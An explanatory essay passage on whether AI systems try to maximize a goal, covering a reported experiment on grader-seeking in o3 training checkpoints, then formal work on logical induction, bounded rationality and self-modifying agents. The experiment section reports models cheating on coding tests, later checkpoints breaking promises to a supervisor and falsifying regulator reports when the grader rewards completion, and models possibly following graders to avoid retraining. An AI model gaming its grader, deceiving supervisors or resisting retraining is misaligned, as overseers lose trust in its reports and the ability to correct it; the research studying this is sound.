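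One belief at a time was not enough. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each model two opposing preferences. In one copy of the model, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. In a second copy the preferences were the other way round. The grader gap is

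(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them).

If a model wrote comprehensions 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, the gap would be 80 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. The researchers repeated this with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law in place of users, and with two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling.

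To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks. It mostly did so on the three other sets of tasks too, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. In a second check, they used models that Redwood Research had trained until they cheated on coding tests. After that training, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

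### The gap during reinforcement learning

The main experiment used four checkpoints saved at successive stages of the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

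On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, which should have affected every pair. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks, for example, but small and uncertain on some others.

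Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that insists on honesty. The other set reversed which one favored honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
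|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint. At the late checkpoint, it multiplied them by nearly 70, with the rate of broken promises going from 9% to 87%. In the 9% condition, the documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished, but the late checkpoint still usually kept its promise, so both its honesty and its dishonesty depended on its belief about the grader. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

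### What the gap reveals about an aim

The experiment resembles the correction answer, but instead of telling the model that V is wrong about an option, it changes what the model believes one party rewards, sets another party against that one, and measures which of them the model's behaviour follows. This is useful for a neural network because nobody can identify the function it maximizes. The origin answer wouldn't have settled the question either. The grader's scores shaped o3's training, but the developers chose the grader to stand for something they wanted, so "what the model was trained to track" could mean either the scores or what the developers wanted.

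On these tasks, beliefs about the grader influenced the late checkpoint more than beliefs about the leadership or users. That counts partly against Turner's expectation. A grader-optimizer cares mainly or only about the score, but the gap measures only relative influence among the parties the researchers chose to include. Another source of guidance, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, might have had more influence than any of them. The style tests also gave the model no error to exploit, because writing single quotes satisfies a grader that prefers them. The broken promises come closer to Turner's concern, because there the model did what it thought would score well at the expense of what it thought its developers wanted.

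The result also comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. It describes checkpoints without safety training, so it is weak evidence about the o3 that the public used. The researchers measured copies with extra training, which they assume changed little besides the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked, so finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

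Evidence from inside a network could help answer this question. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 has distinct internal representations for environments that are easier or harder to exploit for reward. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. Højmark and colleagues class this as awareness of a grader, not as a direct measurement of reward-seeking, because a model can keep track of its grader without seeking reward.

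Even a large gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or as a way to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change it. Models with these two motives would behave alike while the grader had power over them, but might behave very differently once it had none. The experiments can't distinguish the two motives because they varied what the grader rewards, but not whether its rewards have consequences.

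## What would a proof that a search tries to maximize X have to state?

Experiments like the one on o3's checkpoints can only sample a system's behaviour, whereas a proof would cover every case that meets its assumptions. Yudkowsky hoped for such a proof about advanced AI systems, and Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, quoted his account of it in a series of blog posts that includes *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010). The proof would show something like "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs". It would also show that the system keeps this whole property, including the part about keeping it, as it modifies itself. The proof would be about events inside the computer, which are highly deterministic, and would not establish that the system has good effects on the physical world.

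Goertzel calls such a system internally Friendly, where "Friendly" means roughly beneficial to humans, but objects that it may not be physically Friendly. His extreme example is a universe where aliens destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000. A superintelligent system there could choose perfectly by its own beliefs and still get everyone killed. A proof about physical outcomes would have to rule out such cases by assumption, and it would be only as reliable as the physics it used. Goertzel points out that someone in the 1800s could have used the accepted laws of physics to prove that nuclear weapons were impossible.

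This limits what an internal proof is worth when the system's beliefs are false, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had already excluded physical outcomes. The problem nearly disappears in chess, because the program knows the rules exactly and nothing else affects the result. Goertzel describes a similar case, in which a system looks after people who live as simulations in the same computer. Its effects on them are internal events, though someone outside could still attack the computer.

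### The terms that need definitions

Yudkowsky's sentence is informal, and a proof would need a definition for each of these:

- **The objective, X.** A program can apply X only to its own model of the world, so X has to be a function of states in that model. For a program meant to produce diamonds, something in the model has to count as a diamond.
- **The beliefs.** They determine the expected value of each option.
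- **The budget, N.** No realistic program finds the best option on every budget.
- **The comparison class.** "Best" could mean the best of all options, the best of those the search generated, or the best that any program with the same budget would find.
- **The permitted error of V.** As with lookahead, an error of at most ε in every estimate limits the loss to 2ε. Without such an ε, the proof has to limit the loss in some other way.
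- **Preservation.** The proof has to specify which changes the program can make to itself and what must stay the same afterwards.

### A candidate statement

Leaving preservation aside for now, a candidate is that for every belief state b in a stated set, and every budget N,

E_b[X(â)] ≥ max E_b[X(c)] − δ(N),

where the maximum runs over the options c in the comparison class. Here â is the option that the search picks with beliefs b and budget N, E_b is the expected value under those beliefs, and δ(N) is the largest permitted loss at that budget.

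Whether the program in the three-move example satisfies this depends on what "its beliefs" refers to. If it refers to the program's own estimates, A has an expected value of 0.70, no other move has a higher one, and the program passes with δ = 0. If it refers to the beliefs of an ideal reasoner who has worked out every consequence of the known facts, A is worth 0.50 and B is worth 0.60, so the program passes only if δ is at least 0.10.

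If expected value is calculated from the program's own estimates, the statement is almost empty. A program whose evaluator gives every option 0.5 satisfies it with δ = 0 for any objective, because all its options tie for the highest expected value. Under the ideal reasoner's beliefs, the same program can fail badly. If only one of 30 legal moves wins and the others lose, a random choice wins one time in 30, which is 0.97 worse than the best move. The same evaluator would do no harm in a search deep enough to reach the end of every line, and a program that searches that deeply rightly satisfies the statement. A useful statement therefore needs a standard for beliefs that doesn't come from the program's own estimates.

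A lookup table that plays well is harder to exclude. Suppose it stores one move for each chess position. It can satisfy the inequality for one set of beliefs, but its move can't change when the beliefs do. Here are the losses from always playing A or always playing B, before and after evidence arrives that A is worth only 0.50:

| Beliefs | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Loss from playing A | Loss from playing B |
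|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.12 |
| After the evidence | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0 |

If δ is below 0.08, neither move is acceptable in both cases, so the words "for every belief state" exclude this table. They don't exclude a larger table with a separate entry for each belief state, because the statement is only about choices, and such a table could make the same choices as an excellent search. Someone who thinks that trying requires actually comparing options would have to add a clause about the program's inner workings. A limit on the program's length would be simpler. If a belief state records 300 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10^90 possible belief states, and no computer could store a table with that many entries.

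An evaluator that tracks only a correlate of X passes or fails depending on which belief states the proof covers. For example, one agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. In every belief state with the coin on the right, running right and collecting the coin have the same expected value, so the agent passes for both objectives. It fails for the coin objective once the proof also covers a belief state with the coin on the left. A proof about X is therefore equally a proof about any objective that leads to the same choices in every belief state the proof covers.

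If the statement only had to hold on average over belief states, more programs that maximize a mere correlate of X would pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 positions, V and X recommended different moves in 10. If V's move is worse by 0.10 in each of those 10, the average loss is only 0.001, so the program passes with δ = 0.01, but it fails if the statement has to hold in each position separately.

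But the strict version probably excludes every strong Go program too. KataGo almost certainly had a winning position in some of the games it lost to its adversary, and in any such game, one of its moves turned a win into a loss. The strict version allows such a move only if δ is 1. A designer who wants to prove a statement with a smaller δ has to exclude the positions where the program makes these moves, and an opponent may then steer the game towards them.

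δ also needs actual values at budgets the program will have. It isn't enough to prove that δ(N) eventually falls to zero, because a search with every sign in Shannon's formula reversed can also satisfy that.

A statement with all these details is easy to write for a narrow enough set of cases. One example is that a particular chess program, running 1,000 simulations per move, always keeps the best available result in positions with five or fewer pieces. Anyone with a tablebase could check this by running the program on every such position. No tablebase covers most middlegame positions, and computing the ideal reasoner's beliefs there is as infeasible as computing X itself.

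### Beliefs about facts that nobody has computed

Ordinary probability theory can't describe a reasoner with limited computation. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Arithmetic determines every digit of π, so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If that reasoner knows the rules of chess, it must also know the value of every position. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that estimates from limited computation can't be expected to obey these laws.

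*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60%. Each day a slow, reliable process publishes more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using strategies they can compute in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

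Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for all large n. A trader could sell one share at a time, collect 20 cents, and pay out $1 about a tenth of the time. The average profit would be 10 cents per share, with no limit on the total. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem. Similarly, if 60% of a long series of chess positions are won for White, and no fast method can tell which, the inductor's price for "White wins" should approach 60 cents. This gives "expected X" a meaning distinct from both the true value of X and the program's output.

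Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing worth buying or selling. Such prices might not exist if a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price changed. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would want to trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the amounts traded to change continuously with the price, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

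The logical induction algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. The most important drawback for δ(N) is that its guarantees apply in the limit or come with poor bounds on how quickly they take hold. If someone replaced the prices on the first billion days with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

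### Testing promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. In each round, an agent picks one option from a set, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a promised reward.

The agent has to meet two conditions. One is that its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. This condition applies to the options the agent chose, so it directly rules out a lasting optimizer's curse. The other is that if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the tests go badly enough, with the sum of

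reward − promise

over the tests falling without limit.

Suppose the position with moves A, B and C comes up repeatedly. An agent that always plays A and estimates 0.70 gets 0.50 on average, so it violates the condition on overestimates. It could lower its estimate to 0.50 and keep playing A, but then a hypothesis that recommends B and promises 0.59 always promises more than the agent's estimate. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and since B wins 60% of the time, the sum rises by about 0.01 per test on average. The agent therefore can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, so its estimate must eventually stay at 0.59 or above. To average that much, it has to play B at least 80% of the time. Hypotheses that promise 0.599, 0.5999 and so on push this share towards 100%.

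Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an agent that meets their conditions can efficiently identify an option worth at least some amount in every round, its average reward will eventually be at least the average of those amounts. The same holds for options whose payoffs look random to any program with the agent's resources. Given a choice between a sure 0.60 and a distant binary digit of π, worth 0 or 1, standard decision theory's only recommendation is to compute the digit, but an agent that meets the conditions learns to take the 0.60.

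The proof that such agents exist uses an auction among hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount it has saved. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid, and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of savings, but a small allowance lets them eventually bid again. In one version, the allowance for hypothesis i in round t is 1/(t × i²).

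The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 12 over the first 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round. This is a useful guarantee at a finite time, but a good hypothesis may have to wait much longer to win an auction. Suppose the hypothesis that recommends B is number 1,000 on the list, and another hypothesis can always bid 0.58. The one that recommends B must save more than 0.58 before it can win, which takes over 10^250,000 rounds with this allowance. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) shortens the wait to about 84 billion rounds, but raises the limit on the average overestimate in the first 1,000 rounds to about 0.10.

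The theory also restricts which hypotheses an agent can be compared with. If they include everything computable within a given rate of growth in running time, then, apart from trivial cases, an agent that meets the conditions must exceed that rate, so it needs slightly more computation than the hypotheses it tests. A bounded-optimal program, by contrast, belongs to the class of programs it has to match.

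On some decision problems, the candidate statement fails whatever the budget. Suppose option 0 gives a reward of 0.5, and option 1 gives 1 if the program's code chooses option 0 on this problem and 0 otherwise. A program that takes option 0 gets 0.5 when option 1 would have given 1, and a program that takes option 1 gets 0 when it could have had 0.5, so without a source of randomness every program has a regret of at least 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by defining rewards only for options the agent actually takes, and their agent learns to take option 0 almost every time. A proof that still compares the agent's choice with untaken options has to exclude such problems, which can arise whenever other agents predict the program's choices.

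Their criterion covers only the reward in the current round, so it doesn't apply to an agent that accepts a loss now for a gain later. It also gives no general δ(N). According to Oesterheld and colleagues, no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. Results about restricted problems, such as Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, are still possible.

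### Trusting a successor

The last part of Yudkowsky's sentence requires the property to survive self-modification. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action will achieve its goal. It must decide whether to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because if it could work them all out itself, it wouldn't need the successor. Instead, it has to reason that the successor will act only on a proof from T, and that whatever T proves is true.

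Löb's theorem prevents the program from taking that second step. For any statement φ, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T proves φ. The program can therefore rely on the successor's proof of φ only if it has its own proof of φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proved "if T proves φ, then φ" without proving φ. Adding "φ is false" to T would then give a consistent theory, T′. T′ would prove that T doesn't prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But T not proving φ is equivalent to T′ being consistent, so T′ would prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

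Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. (An agent "tiles" if it approves of successors like itself, so that the pattern repeats.) One way around it is to give the program stronger axioms than its successor, including the axiom that the successor's axioms prove only true statements. But each successor then needs weaker axioms than the program it replaces, so a program that starts with ten such levels runs out after ten replacements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid the obstacle, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

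The searches in earlier sections act on estimates instead of proofs, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch a proof that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent could still modify itself when it is indifferent, so the result doesn't prove that the agent stays the same.

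One assumption is that the act of modification itself brings no reward or punishment. Another is that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. The most demanding assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, roughly requires the agent to expect at least as much from "whichever action turns out to score highest" as from the best specific action it can name. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

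The optimizer's curse can make this assumption fail. In the earlier example with 100 options, the winner's estimate averaged 3.55 and its true value averaged 1.77. An agent that knows these averages expects 1.77 from whatever its later search picks, but its evaluator still rates a particular option at 3.55. It would therefore rather hard-code that option now than leave the choice to its later search. Halving its estimates, as before, would remove this incentive.

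The proof uses the assumption only once, so a small error in the assumption has a limited effect. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of unsigned working notes, points out that if the assumption is wrong by at most ε, the agent never prefers a modification by more than ε. Nobody has yet shown that ε is small for an agent with limited computation. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, but conclude that it needs further conditions before it can support such a theorem. Their agent chooses actions by what it would have wanted to commit to under its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs are close to arbitrary.

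Practical systems mostly do without proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a program that rewrites its own code, named after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design that changes itself only in provably beneficial ways. In practice, most changes cannot be proven beneficial, so the newer program tests each one on coding benchmarks. The benchmark score is another estimate V, so the optimizer's curse applies to it too.

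Goertzel proposed making preservation easier by keeping part of the program fixed. In his design, one component searches for new programs, another predicts what each would lead to, and a separate evaluator scores how well that outcome meets the goal. A fixed program then installs the best candidate. Goertzel conjectured that this system would provably keep its structure while pursuing its goal, as long as the evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He posted no proof and expected the evaluator to be the harder problem.

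Goertzel changed the design because of a discussion with Abram Demski, who questioned whether the evaluator could be a simple program. In the new design, the system learns faster programs that approximate the evaluator's output. If it then uses these approximations to choose its next program, it is again ranking options by V, and assuming that the evaluator is correct no longer implies that the scores used to make the choice are correct.
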